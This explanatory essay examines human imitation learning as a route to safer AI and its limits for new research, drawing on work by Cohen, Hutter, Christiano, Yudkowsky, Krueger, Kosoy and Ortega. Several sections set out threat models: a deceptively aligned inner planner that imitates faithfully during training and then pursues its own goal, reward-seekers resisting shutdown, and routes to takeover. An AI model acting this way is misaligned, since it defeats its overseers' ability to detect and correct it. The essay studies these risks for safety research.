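# Imitating human decisions as a route to safer AI, and its limits for new research

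## What would it mean for an AI to act as a human would?

Human imitation is a proposal in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Developers would record what people do and train an AI to do the same in the same circumstances, rather than give it a goal and let it find whatever means work best. The hope is that an AI that imitates decent people will not find the disastrous strategies that no decent person would choose. The idea took shape around 2015 and still has defenders. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, try to rebut six arguments that an advanced imitator would put humanity at risk of extinction. The obvious worry is that an imitator would be less useful, since people want advanced AI largely for things that nobody has managed yet, and it is unclear how far copying can go towards those.

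### The basic terms

A commuter might cycle to work on nine out of ten dry mornings and take the bus on the others, but nearly always take the bus when it rains. These habits make up a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Nobody has to write the rule down, and the commuter may not know the probabilities herself.

A demonstrator is the person or group whose recorded actions an AI learns from. An imitator is an AI trained to output what the demonstrator would do in the same situation. To build one, an engineer might record the weather and what the demonstrator did each morning for a few months, then adjust a program until it predicts those choices as well as it can. The program becomes an agent when the engineer lets it act on its predictions. Researchers call this method imitation learning. Wen, Lin and colleagues define it in *Fighting Copycat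 Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* as training policies that map observations to the actions an expert would choose.

Reinforcement learning instead makes actions more likely when they earn reward, whether or not a person would take them. If the engineer rewards the program for every minute it saves on the journey, it learns to take a better route at first, and then perhaps to run red lights, which the commuter never does. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues give a video-game example in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the 2016 research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A learner rewarded for its score will exploit a high-scoring glitch if it finds one and ignore the game, and a more capable learner is better at finding glitches.

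Distribution shift is a difference between the situations seen in training and those met in use. If the commuter's log runs from April to September, the imitator has no example to copy when the first snow falls. Sometimes the shift is harder to see, because the training data contain a coincidence that doesn't hold in use. Taylor and colleagues pass on a story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had prepared microscope slides of different kinds of bugs on different days. A program learned to tell the bugs apart with remarkable accuracy by using the size of the bubbles in the slides, which varied with the day. One form of this problem is specific to imitators. Wen and colleagues observed that when an expert's actions change slowly, an imitator can learn to repeat the expert's previous action instead of responding to the scene. A driver who is braking now was probably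 braking a moment ago, so an imitator that repeats the last action can match the log closely and still drive badly.

### Measuring the gap between a person and a copy

A real imitator will rarely match its demonstrator exactly, so it helps to have a number for the gap. The usual one is the KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler), which measures, in units called nats, how far one probability distribution departs from another. For each action, divide the demonstrator's probability P by the imitator's probability Q and take the natural logarithm. Then average the results, weighting each action by how often the demonstrator takes it:

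KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) × ln[P(a)/Q(a)]

If the commuter cycles on 90% of dry mornings and her imitator on 80%, the sum is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.106 − 0.069 ≈ 0.037 nats.

A perfect copy would give a divergence of zero. If an observer has the commuter's log and must work out whether she or the imitator produced it, a divergence of 0.037 means that each morning typically raises the odds that the commuter did by only about 4%. Divergences add up over independent mornings, so after 100 of them the total is 3.7 nats and the odds have reached roughly 39 to 1. An imitator can therefore be very close to a person at every step and still be easy to tell apart over a whole run. For this reason, a claim that an AI is human-typical, meaning likely under the distribution of what people do, has to specify whether it refers to single steps or whole outcomes.

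The measure is also asymmetric. Swapping the commuter and the imitator in the formula changes the result to 0.044. The difference is small, but its cause matters. The formula averages over what the demonstrator does, so it heavily penalizes an imitator that leaves out something she does (infinitely, if the imitator gives that action no chance at all) but only lightly penalizes one that adds something she would never do. An imitator that copied her perfectly on 99 mornings in 100 and ran red lights on the other one would have a divergence of only 0.01 nats, so a low divergence does not rule out rare disasters.

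### Three targets that people confuse

"What a human would do" can mean what one particular person would do, what a population does in all its variety, or what most people do. These can lead to different behaviour even in simple cases. Suppose that in the commuter's town half the people drive to work, 30% take the bus and 20% cycle. On a dry morning, an imitator of the commuter will almost certainly cycle. An imitator that samples from the town will drive, take the bus or cycle in the same proportions as the town's people. An AI that always takes the most common action will drive every day.

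An AI that copies one person inherits that person's skills and faults, so the choice of person matters a lot. Sampling from a population avoids that choice but may combine habits that no individual has together. However, a good enough predictor can use context to narrow the population, so the right opening text can lead it to imitate one person approximately. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that a language model continuing a speech by Barack Obama needs a model of Obama in particular, and that one continuing a forum thread needs models of the people arguing in it.

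Always taking the most common action is the strangest of these options, though it sounds cautious. The commuter usually cycles, so an AI following this rule would cycle every dry morning. She would have only about a 12% chance of going 20 dry mornings without taking the bus, and less than a one-in-a-billion chance of going 200. The AI's sequence of choices can therefore be very unlike a human's even when each choice is typical. The rule also removes every minority choice, including those of the rare person who tries something different, which makes it poorly suited to research.

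Ordinary prediction training rewards a program for matching how often a person makes each choice, rather than for picking the most common one. The standard score is the negative logarithm of the probability the program gave to what actually happened, averaged over the record; lower is better. On the commuter's dry mornings, a forecast of 90% cycling averages 0.325 nats and a forecast of 80% averages 0.362. The difference, 0.037, is the KL divergence from before. A program that gives cycling a probability of 100% does worst, because it incurs an infinite penalty the first time she takes the bus. An engineer can still make the finished program output its top choice every time, but that is a separate decision about how to use it.

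### Where the proposal came from

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used the name "copycat" for an agent that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay from Christiano's blog on AI control, begins with the question of what it means for a person to be in the AI's situation, since people don't have robot arms or raw sensor feeds. Christiano pictures the user operating the machine by remote control and producing outputs in exactly the same format as the AI. If the user knows things that the machine can't observe, the machine has to predict the user's behaviour from its own sensor readings. If the user does the job badly, as people often do when steering robots by hand, a person helped by a simpler AI can demonstrate the task instead, and the next AI imitates the pair.

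A copycat is attractive because, in Christiano's words, it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It won't plot to take over the world unless its user would. In his Arbital essay, Christiano nonetheless considers the approach seriously flawed, because a machine that cannot match a person exactly may differ from that person in unhelpful ways.

In *Imitation-based agent*, a reference entry last updated in June 2016, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky defines the idea by contrasting two central loops. A standard agent observes, predicts and acts, while an imitation-based agent, or "pseudoagent", outputs the behaviour closest to what a reference human would do. Yudkowsky credits Christiano with inventing it as the base case of larger schemes in which AIs imitate people who already have AI help. He gives two reasons for interest in it. The target is much easier to define with existing supervised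 learning (training on examples with known answers), and he says it may remove bad behaviour that comes from pursuing goals and that the reference human would clearly not show.

The MIRI agenda of the same year listed "robust human imitation" among its eight open problems. The goal is for a system to do "what a trusted human would have done, given some time to think", which goes beyond reproducing what someone did. Taylor and colleagues then posed a simpler, mathematical version of the problem. A system has a large set of questions that one particular human has answered, and it must give the sort of answer that person would give to a new question. The challenge is to train it with a statistical guarantee that its answers will eventually be reliably good. They had no solution, and they doubted that imitation would extend to difficult work, such as an engineer designing a new type of jet engine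 or a topologist answering mathematical questions. They thought that a system might need a detailed psychological model of a human to imitate such people, and that learning this model could be much harder than learning engineering directly.

Michael Cohen's *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019) proposes a concrete way to gather the data. A group of people lives in a house with a computer, which shows them images, videos and audio files, and they respond at the keyboard. Their keystrokes are the actions, and everything that happens between keystrokes is an observation. They are meant to be happy people who earnestly try to follow instructions. The demonstrator is the household as a unit, so the imitator has to reproduce the result of whatever the members settle among themselves before one of them types.

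A learning program uses the recordings to pick the single most probable policy from a set assumed to contain the true one. This differs from picking the most probable action, because the chosen policy can still assign 90% probability to one action and 10% to another. Once the developers are satisfied, they stop training and run the policy as it is. Cohen assumed unlimited computing power for the argument and granted that a real version would need approximations. The aim was for many copies, running much faster than human thought, to do work that might together be enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

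### How developers make a leading language model in 2026

The closest large-scale counterpart to Cohen's household is pre-training, the first stage of building a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. The model receives the beginning of a document, such as a book, a news article, a piece of code or a forum conversation, and learns to predict what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The training score is the negative logarithm described above. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, makes the link to imitation explicit, noting that next-token prediction induces a policy. The text so far is the situation, the next token is the action, and the demonstrators are all the people who wrote the documents.

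Predicting text well takes more than a feel for style. If a document contains the problem 347 × 28 and the start of a worked solution, as in an example from Marks and colleagues, a model can only continue it well if it has learned how to multiply. The first stage of training produces a base model, which can even serve as a rough assistant. Developers give it a few sample conversations with a helpful assistant, fourteen in one early experiment, and it continues in the same way. A base model is about as close to a pure imitator as general-purpose AI gets, but it doesn't imitate only humans, because developers now include text that other models wrote in its training data, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 states.

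The second stage changes what the training rewards. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial for the power industry, describes the pipeline that the leading models share. After pre-training comes fine-tuning on example instructions and responses, which is more imitation. Reinforcement learning follows. The reward may come from a second model that has learned which answers people prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or a sum comes out right. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the usual objective, here in simplified notation:

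maximise the average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

Here r is the reward for giving answer y to request x, π is the model in training, and π_ref is a reference model, typically the model as it stood before this stage. The KL term penalizes π for moving away from π_ref. It averages over the new model's answers, the opposite direction from the commuter example, so it heavily penalizes answers that the reference model would almost never give. But it keeps the new model close to an earlier model rather than to people, and the developer sets the penalty's strength, β, which can be zero.

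Reward now shapes much of what the best systems can do. OpenAI's reasoning models produce a long chain of thought before they answer, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that they learn to do this through reinforcement learning, which also teaches them to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, although more computing power in the initial training also continues to help. No leading system is therefore a pure imitator. It is unclear how much of the human pattern survives reward training, and Anthropic has raised the worry that longer and more intensive reward training could make models less like the characters they learned from human text.

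This makes the evidence on the doubt about the topologist harder to interpret. AI systems now produce new mathematics. For example, mathematicians knew that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 240 of each other, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page reports that Astra helped bring that figure down to 186. But Astra had been through both stages, so we can't tell from this result what the first stage could have done alone.

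People make discoveries by reading, calculating, guessing and checking, and most of the individual steps are ordinary behaviour. An agent that stays human-typical might therefore be able to do new research, even though a discovery is by definition something no demonstrator has produced, and so seems a very unlikely output for an imitator. Whether an imitator could make discoveries this way depends on how unusual the remaining steps have to be, and on whether anything in the record shows how people take them.

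## Why might an imitator be safer than an AI that pursues a goal?

The reason to accept an imitator's limits is that it should become safer as it improves, because it acts more like a person. As a reward-seeker improves, it gets closer to the highest reward it can get by any route, including routes its developers would hate. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent seeking near-certainty of maximal reward over the long run has to guard against anything that could switch it off or change its reward, including people, who can do both.

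In a paper published in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, Cohen and Hutter argue that a very advanced imitator probably won't take control of everyone and then let them die. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and they say very few people who did would accept human extinction. An AI that did these things would be a bad imitation on both counts and easy to tell from a person, whereas a very advanced imitator should imitate well. They conclude that anyone who predicts otherwise needs a careful argument in which every step is plausible.

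The conclusion only covers extinction. People lie, steal and start wars, and an imitator of people might do the same. The historical premise is also weakened by the fact that nobody has ever had the means to take total control, so the record can't show what people would do with them. Many rulers have conquered whatever was within reach. This matters less if the imitator has only human abilities, because then it lacks the means too. It matters more for something like Cohen's 2019 plan, where many copies run much faster than human thought, since no household has ever been in that position. The argument then depends on the second premise, that a person with total power would still want other people to exist. That seems right for most people, though perhaps not for all.

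### A bound on what people never do

The KL divergence makes "a good imitation" precise, and it also limits how often an imitator can do something that people never do. Let δ be the divergence from the human to the imitator over everything that might happen in a whole episode, such as a month's work at a computer. Let q be the probability that the imitator causes a particular event that the human never causes, such as deliberately wiping the company's backups.

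Now ignore everything about the episode except whether the backups survived. Throwing away detail can't make two distributions easier to tell apart, so the divergence that remains is at most δ. Only two outcomes are left. The human wipes the backups with probability 0 and leaves them alone with probability 1, while the imitator's probabilities are q and 1 − q. The formula weights each outcome by the human's probability, so the first outcome contributes nothing and the second gives

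ln[1/(1 − q)] ≤ δ, and therefore q ≤ 1 − e^(−δ).

For small δ, the right-hand side is roughly δ itself, so a total divergence of 0.01 nats allows about a 1% chance of the event.

As Cohen and colleagues note, the divergence over a whole run equals the expected sum of the divergences at each step. If an imitator diverges by an average of 10^-6 nats per action over a run of 100,000 actions, δ is 0.1 and the bound is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%, which is uncomfortably high for an imitator this accurate. The imperfect imitator in the commuter example diverged by about 37,000 times as much per action.

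Getting the bound below 1% requires an error of about 10^-7 nats per action, and getting it below one in a million requires about 10^-11. The bound also rises with episode length. At 10^-6 nats per action, ten million actions give a δ of 10 and a bound above 99.99%, which is effectively no guarantee.

However, 9.5% is a ceiling, not an estimate. An imitator reaches it only if it copies the human perfectly in every other respect, so that all of its error comes from the one disaster. Ordinary mistakes, such as odd word choices and clumsy plans, also count toward the divergence but hurt no one. If the human caused the disaster in one episode in a thousand rather than never, the ceiling would rise only to about 10%.

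The per-action error has to be an average over the situations the human would encounter in the same job, so an error measured on familiar work gives no guarantee in new situations. The divergence is also measured in the less protective direction. In the other direction, any finite value would rule out actions the human never takes, but Cohen and colleagues point out that training a model to imitate typically keeps only the weaker measure small.

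### Why a good test score doesn't reveal the gap

Developers can't simply read δ off a test. What they measure is the loss, the same negative-logarithm score that training uses, on material held back from training. This number has two parts:

loss = randomness of the human's behaviour + KL divergence

The randomness is called entropy. The engineer can calculate it for the commuter and subtract it from the loss, because dry mornings recur and he can count how often she cycles on them. If he had only the loss, he couldn't tell her imperfect imitator from a perfect copy of someone slightly less regular, who cycles on about 88% of dry mornings. Written text is closer to the case where he has only the loss. Almost every long passage occurs once, so nobody can count how often people would have continued it in a particular way.

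The best language models don't seem to have reached the lowest possible loss either. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports the loss of four models on several kinds of text, with up to about 10,000 characters of context. It treats the loss as an upper bound on the entropy of real text. On web pages, the loss was still falling at the longest contexts, with no sign of levelling off.

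Scheibner and colleagues also compared each model's loss with the uncertainty implied by its own probabilities. For three of the four models, the two matched closely at long contexts. A perfect imitator would show this match, but they warn that it has other possible explanations. For example, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning gets an exact match without being able to tell which days will be rainy.

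Estimating the entropy separately and subtracting it would require a very precise estimate. Badger and Neligeorge (2025) write in *Know Your Limits* that accurate estimates from today's standard language models are computationally infeasible. They propose a more efficient design, which they tested on models of up to 250 million parameters, very small by current standards. They also report that large models compress a varied collection of text to around 0.54 or 0.55 bits per byte. An error of 0.01 bits per byte in the entropy estimate would be about 7,000 times the per-action error in the example above, and the error per token would be larger still because a typical token contains several bytes. Sampling noise is another obstacle. If the loss varies by about one nat from token to token, measuring its average to within a millionth of a nat takes around a trillion tokens.

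Losses are more useful for showing that an imitator is bad. When two models are tested on the same data, human randomness adds equally to both losses, so it cancels out in the difference between them. If a new model's loss is 0.01 nats per token lower than an old one's, the old model's divergence must be at least that large, or at least 1,000 nats over 100,000 tokens. The bound is useless at that level. I expect this is true of most existing language models, since new models keep beating old ones by margins of this size.

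The safety of a real imitator therefore depends on what its errors affect. A δ of 1,000 nats may do no damage if the errors are spread across harmless details, but even a small δ could be enough for a disaster if something inside the imitator steers them towards one outcome.

### Could training put a planner inside the imitator?

An inner planner, which much of the literature calls a "mesa-optimizer", is a goal-pursuing process that training might produce inside an imitator. It could behave like the human at almost every step and depart from human behaviour only where that served its own goal, which is the worst case the bound allows. Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper is about whether this could happen.

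An imitator might plan because the people it imitates plan. Cohen and Hutter quote a 2023 post in which Yudkowsky argued that anything able to simulate a human doing means-end reasoning (choosing steps because they lead to a goal) must itself contain the ability to do it. They complete the argument by saying that this reasoning process will probably discover that the best way to achieve its ends is to gain control over humans, and so will do that.

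They reply that the argument treats two kinds of planning as one. People plan in a slightly lazy way that usually works quite well, and an imitator needs that kind of planning to predict what they do. It has no obvious need for the kind that would lead it to take over every available resource.

They also think the argument rests on a confusion between working out a plan and carrying it out. Suppose the imitator is predicting someone who wants to manufacture computers and has an email account and a bank account. A planning process inside the imitator might work out which emails would get the computers made, but working this out doesn't send them. The process would be dangerous if it planned which values to write into the memory of the machine it runs on, but simulating a person never requires that.

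This second reply is weaker once an engineer connects the imitator to a real email account, because the emails then go out. At that point, people are protected by the plan being the kind a human would make, so it matters whether training finds the human way of planning or something near it.

The AI researcher David Krueger, in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), reasons that a flexible model biased toward simple explanations and trained on human decisions should learn a good approximation of the process behind them, which includes planning. The model probably won't learn this process exactly, so it might plan with different aims from the human's, which could be dangerous. For example, a person might plan a few weeks ahead, while the model learns the same planning without the time limit.

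In a later exchange with Cohen, Krueger said that the worry was about superhuman planning, which is presumably simpler to describe than human planning. "Get X done" is a shorter instruction than "get X done as a human would", which requires spelling out human habits, blind spots and scruples as well. If some of the recorded actions look just like efficient pursuit of X, the model may learn the shorter description. In the next similar situation, it will then pursue X in the best way available, which for many goals includes taking control of anything that might interfere.

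Cohen and Hutter answer that a predictor has to account for the whole record. A model that said "people act like people, except in these three contexts, where they act optimally" would be more complicated than one without the exceptions. More importantly, the record contains no optimal action in the dangerous sense. Someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper is trying hard, but is not taking over the world to make sure that the paper succeeds. The argument they are answering works only if "competent" means ordinary diligence in the human data and world domination in the model's actions.

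That seems convincing for an ideal predictor that weighs every explanation against all the evidence. Krueger also called it a very good argument, but he pictured a neural network learning in a series of "aha" moments. It might first discover planning in general and only later add the human limits, which would leave a dangerous period in between. Cohen and Hutter's paper answers a similar worry by arguing that if a small change would make an explanation fit better, an advanced learning algorithm will probably make it. This period also looks harmless if the network is only learning from a fixed record, since its outputs at that stage are only scored. The period would matter if the planner could survive until deployment.

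According to the deceptive alignment argument, training a network to imitate a human might instead produce one that pursues its own goal. Cohen and Hutter adapt the argument from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Training adjusts a neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes, so that it gives more probability to what the human did. One network that would score well simulates the human and reports the result. Another contains a planner with its own goal. This planner believes that it is running on a computer on Earth, that a bad prediction during training will change its parameters, and that its outputs after training will affect the world. It therefore predicts human behaviour faithfully during training, to keep its parameters as they are, and pursues its own goal afterwards. Both networks get the same training score, so developers can't use the score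 to tell them apart.

Cohen and Hutter first question where the planner's beliefs would come from. Training favours a planner only for helping with the current prediction. The planner never sees its choices affect anything outside the network, so the simplest picture of its situation is a short computation that ends when the network makes its prediction. It may know a great deal about Earth without a model of how its choices could change things there.

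Their other objection is that further training should degrade the planner. To score well, the deceptive network must contain a part that predicts what a human would do. During training, the planner's only useful job is to approve that part's answer every time, and a component that automatically approves every answer would do the job equally well. Further training should therefore put the planner's parameters to better use, such as spotting exceptions. The planner can't prevent this by choosing its outputs cleverly, because only the faithful output serves its purpose.

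They acknowledge that this is "not a knockdown argument", because it depends on how the network is built. If the planner and the human-predicting part share parameters, it is harder to see how one would decay while the other improves. They still expect decay, as when a network learns to classify both pictures and music, then trains only on pictures and gets worse at music.

The objection about beliefs seems weaker for language models than for imitators in general. Their training text describes how developers train and deploy language models, so it contains the facts a deceptive planner would need. It may also include text written by earlier models, and some understanding of what an AI's outputs do could help a model predict that text. Cohen and Hutter could fairly respond that a model can know these facts without having a planner that applies them to itself. They also note that Hubinger and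 colleagues argued only that deceptive alignment could happen, and drew their examples from agents trained by reward.

Cohen and Hutter's last three rebuttals address more exotic routes to the same end. One is that a process directing the imitator's attention might seize the world's resources to improve its predictions. They reply that the simplest model of its own effects covers only those inside the computation. Christiano once suggested that a predictor might consider it plausible that distant intelligent beings are generating its data and will insert harmful errors. They reply that the same explanation without the beings is simpler. The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a model that comes to believe it is inside a story about an AI takeover. They reply that a human author couldn't write a takeover plan that works in reality.

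### Imitating a planner, or planning in order to imitate

These replies assume that an imitator needs roughly the abilities of the people it imitates. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting people can take much more ability. Suppose a web page lists the product of two large primes, followed by the primes. Its author only had to choose the primes and multiply them, but a model that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes. Likewise, a scientist reports the result of an experiment after running it, while the model has to guess the result in advance. Even human mistakes are harder to predict than to make. An actress who perfectly plays an error-prone person must understand that person well, but needn't be error-prone herself.

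Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking as humans do. Readers who commented on the essay mostly accepted that nothing in the task stops a model's abilities at the human level, but several denied that this shows how capable a model will be or how it will think. Chess has no upper limit on performance either, and we can't infer from that how well a particular player does or how that player thinks. A model that can't factor large numbers scores slightly worse on a page that requires it. A model could also be superhuman at prediction without having a goal. The essay weakens the assumption that imitators need only human abilities, but someone still has to show how a planner with its own aims would arise.

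Christiano distinguishes between an AI that optimises because it is imitating people who optimise and one that imitates because it is optimising. The first kind might write out the reasoning of an engineer who wants to build a lighter bridge, and its planning comes with human aims and limits. In the second kind, an internal planner has selected predicting humans as the best action in its situation. The human behaviour then depends on the planner's choices and could stop if those choices changed.

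Christiano thought that the language models of the time clearly belonged to the first kind, because they solved problems much more readily when imitating a human problem-solver than when given a text they could predict only by solving a hard problem. He counted each stronger model of this kind as weak evidence that the second kind would arrive later than people feared. He thought the practical question was whether a dangerous inner planner would appear before imitators became superhuman in useful ways. Imitators might become superhuman without such a planner, for instance by running fast or by imitating people who have extra help.

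The AI safety theorist Vanessa Kosoy gave a reason to expect the second kind eventually. Her argument assumes that training favours explanations that are short and don't take too much computation. A full description of a human brain is very long, so an imitator that contains one is at a great disadvantage. But evolution and the rest of the world explain many of the brain's features, and a good enough reasoner could work those features out. Training might therefore favour a short description of such a reasoner over the long description of a brain.

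The idea that the reasoner would have goals comes from the mathematical theories of agency that Kosoy works on, in which reasoning this sophisticated can't be fully separated from choosing actions for a purpose. This is the most contestable part of the argument, because it assumes those theories are a good guide to what neural networks learn. On Kosoy's account, the change should come before an AI succeeds at any task that needs reasoning as sophisticated as inferring facts about brains from facts about the wider world. Kosoy couldn't turn this into a concrete milestone, and found it plausible that the models of the time had not reached that point.

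Another participant objected that processes which learn or search are short to describe but slow to run. A network has limited computation for each prediction, which may favour stored habits over an elaborate reasoner. Kosoy replied that emulating a brain already takes a lot of computation and a planner might add little to it, so only an extreme penalty on slow computation would exclude the planner, and such a penalty might damage learning in other ways. Neither side had measurements of how training large networks balances short descriptions against fast computation.

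### An imitator that asks for help

Designers may be able to limit an inner planner without knowing whether one exists. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed an imitator that keeps several models of the demonstrator that fit the record reasonably well. It gives each possible action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns. When the models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose. It asks less often as the models come to agree.

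In their toy example, the demonstrator is a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. A client quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. Over 32,768 time steps, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times, and in 20 runs no client ever quit.

The design also gives a guarantee in the more protective direction of the KL divergence, so an event that is sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the imitator, although the upper bound on its probability falls slowly as the event gets rarer. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post announcing the work, applies this to a model containing a planner that acts like the human until the right moment to deviate. At that moment, its predictions must differ from those of an honest model, and the imitator asks for help instead of acting.

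This only works if the models the imitator considers include an honest one. The proof assumes that they include the true demonstrator, which Cohen and colleagues admit is unrealistic in many settings. Kosoy's argument also casts doubt on this assumption, because honest descriptions of a human may be so long that planners crowd them out. The full method also takes far too much computation to run, and Cohen and colleagues wrote in their 2024 paper that the tools to evaluate it by experiment didn't yet exist.

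A more direct test would be to train ever larger models on human behaviour alone and look for planners inside them. The leading systems are unsuitable for this test because they were also trained with rewards, and any planner found in them might have come from that training.

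## Which human actions never reach the training data?

The safety case for imitation assumes that developers have a record of what people do, but most of that record is text people wrote, with some video and some logs of clicks and keystrokes. Much of what makes a person's actions sensible is not recorded, and this gap may be largest in research.

Suppose a biochemist spends a week measuring how fast an enzyme works at different temperatures. In her paper, published a year later, that week's work appears only as one point on a graph and half a sentence in the methods section.

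The researcher's thoughts between outputs never reach the training data. On Monday she considered five temperatures, decided she would learn nothing from two of them, and wrote only the other three in her notebook, which has no record of the two she rejected.

The paper also omits information she had from being in the room. When an air bubble passes through the pump on her instrument, it spoils the reading and makes the pump click, so she repeats the measurement whenever she hears a click. She never writes this down, because it would be obvious to anyone there.

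Meanwhile, her brain was changing as she learned. She ruined one sample in three on Monday and almost none by Friday, and she now has a feel for which results to distrust. A log of her actions would show the improvement but not the changes that produced it. (Whether an imitator could copy the learning itself, and not just its results, is a separate problem.)

Finally, some of the researcher's work was never recorded. On Tuesday an experiment failed because a solution had gone off, and she poured the solution away. On Wednesday she wrote two pages explaining an odd result, realised she was wrong and deleted them. All week she held the pipette at an angle she couldn't have described to a student.

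Better recording would capture some of what is missing. A keystroke logger would have caught the deleted pages, and a microphone would have caught the click. Other records also contain some of it, such as chemists' forum complaints about air bubbles and programmers' code histories. But no camera or microphone could have recorded the two temperatures she rejected in her head. A hidden step is a thought, perception or act of learning that shapes a person's action without entering the record. The records that imitators learn from leave out many such steps.

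### Words as the surface of thought

In item 32 of *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky argues against imitation on the grounds that "words only trace our real thoughts". He thinks nobody can put the thinking underneath the words in a dataset, so it isn't available to copy. He concludes that it is hard, and probably impossible, to train a powerful system entirely by imitating human words. He allows one exception, a system powerful enough to contain "inner intelligences figuring out the humans", but says such a system would no longer really be working as imitated human thought.

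If item 32 is right, an imitator either stays weak because it lacks the hidden steps, or becomes strong because something inside it reasons about people. TheAI in the second case is the kind Christiano worried about, an imitator with an inner planner. We can't settle the matter by looking at today's leading models, because they have also had reward training.

A formula makes the argument easier to assess. Let x be everything in the record so far, a the next recorded action, and h a hidden step. Then

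P(a | x) = Σ P(h | x) × P(a | h, x),

where the sum runs over all the hidden steps that might have occurred. Training scores an imitator only on the left-hand side. Any combination of hidden steps that adds up to the right total gets the same score.

Say the pump clicks during 30% of readings and spoils them, and the biochemist repeats all of those and no others. If spoiled readings look ordinary on the page, nobody can tell from the notebook which ones she will repeat. Given only the notebook, the probability that she repeats any one reading is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. An imitator with no information about the pump could repeat 30% of readings at random. It would predict her choices as well as anyone could from the notebook, so its divergence from her would be zero. But of the 30 spoiled readings in every 100, it would repeat only about nine, and the other 21 or so would go into the results.

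The gap becomes visible when something changes. If she moves to a laboratory with a worse pump, which clicks on 80% of readings, she will repeat 80% of them, while the imitator will still repeat 30%. The divergence then rises from zero to about 0.53 nats per reading, roughly fourteen times that of the commuter's imperfect copy.

The same thing can happen when h is a thought. One student may understand a method of proof while another has only memorised which exercises require it. They may hand in identical homework all term, and you could distinguish them only by giving them an unfamiliar problem.

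### When the demonstrator knows something the imitator doesn't

Private information causes a further problem once the imitator starts to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this problem with two boxes. One box holds a prize and the other a frog, and either arrangement is equally likely. Someone tells the demonstrator where the prize is, and she opens that box. The imitator learns from many recordings of this, but the recordings don't include what she was told.

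Its predictions are all correct. Before she moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once she opens box 1, it infers that the prize is there, because she always knows where it is, and predicts with certainty that she will find it.

Now the imitator has to choose for itself. It samples from its prediction, which amounts to tossing a coin, and opens box 1. Then it applies the inference that worked so well before: someone opened box 1, so the prize must be in box 1. Writing θ for the box that holds the prize, it calculates

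P(prize | opened 1) = P(θ=1 | opened 1) × 1 + P(θ=2 | opened 1) × 0 = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1.

The true chance is 1/2, because the imitator's coin flip was independent of the prize's location. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion. The imitator can avoid it by treating its own action as an intervention, written do(a), which is not evidence about anything that came before it. The probabilities of θ then do not change, and the sum becomes 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2.

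This example also shows a problem with applying the earlier safety bound. The demonstrator never finds a frog. Her imitator opens each box exactly as often as she does, so its error in predicting her actions is zero, yet it finds a frog half the time. The bound still holds, because the divergence over the whole episode, including the frogs, is ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), which permits exactly that chance. But adding up the errors in predicted actions would give zero, because that shortcut only works if the imitator and the demonstrator have the same information.

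A delusion can reinforce itself over many steps. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator knows the best arm and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. They ran the imitator for 20 rounds, three times with the mistake and three times without. With the mistake, the imitator settled mainly on a wrong arm in two of the three runs, and in one of those it won only five rounds. All three runs without the mistake ended on the best arm.

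In their example, the deluded imitator becomes more confident in arm 3 even after pulling it and losing. When it pulls arm 3, it reasons that a demonstrator would be six times as likely to do that if arm 3 were the best as if some other arm were (60% against 10%), so it multiplies its odds that arm 3 is best by six. A loss is a third as likely if arm 3 is the best (25% against 75%), so losing should cut those odds to a third. Together, the pull and the loss double the odds.

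Language models can make the same mistake, because people write text knowing things that the text doesn't mention. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says there are cheeseburgers on the menu. When the customer corrects it, it agrees that there are tacos, but when the customer asks again, it goes back to cheeseburgers. The people who wrote such sentences in its training data could usually see the menu, so a sentence about cheeseburgers was good evidence that the menu had them. The assistant treats its own sentence as the same kind of evidence, even though it hasn't seen the menu.

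Published science partly resembles the case of the two boxes. Researchers mostly write up a method after finding out that it worked, so the methods chosen in the literature tend to succeed. If an imitator of that literature picks a method more or less at random, it could be as confident as the researchers were without having their reasons.

To correct this mistake, Ortega and colleagues let the imitator act and have a demonstrator who knows the hidden facts say what she would have done at each point. With only a fixed set of recordings, training can't continue once the imitator opens a different box from the one the demonstrator opened, because nobody recorded what would have happened next. Switching to a recording that starts with the imitator's choice doesn't help, since the prize may have been in a different box in that recording. The problem would remain even if the recordings covered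 every possible sequence of events, and in 2021 Ortega and colleagues considered it unsolved.

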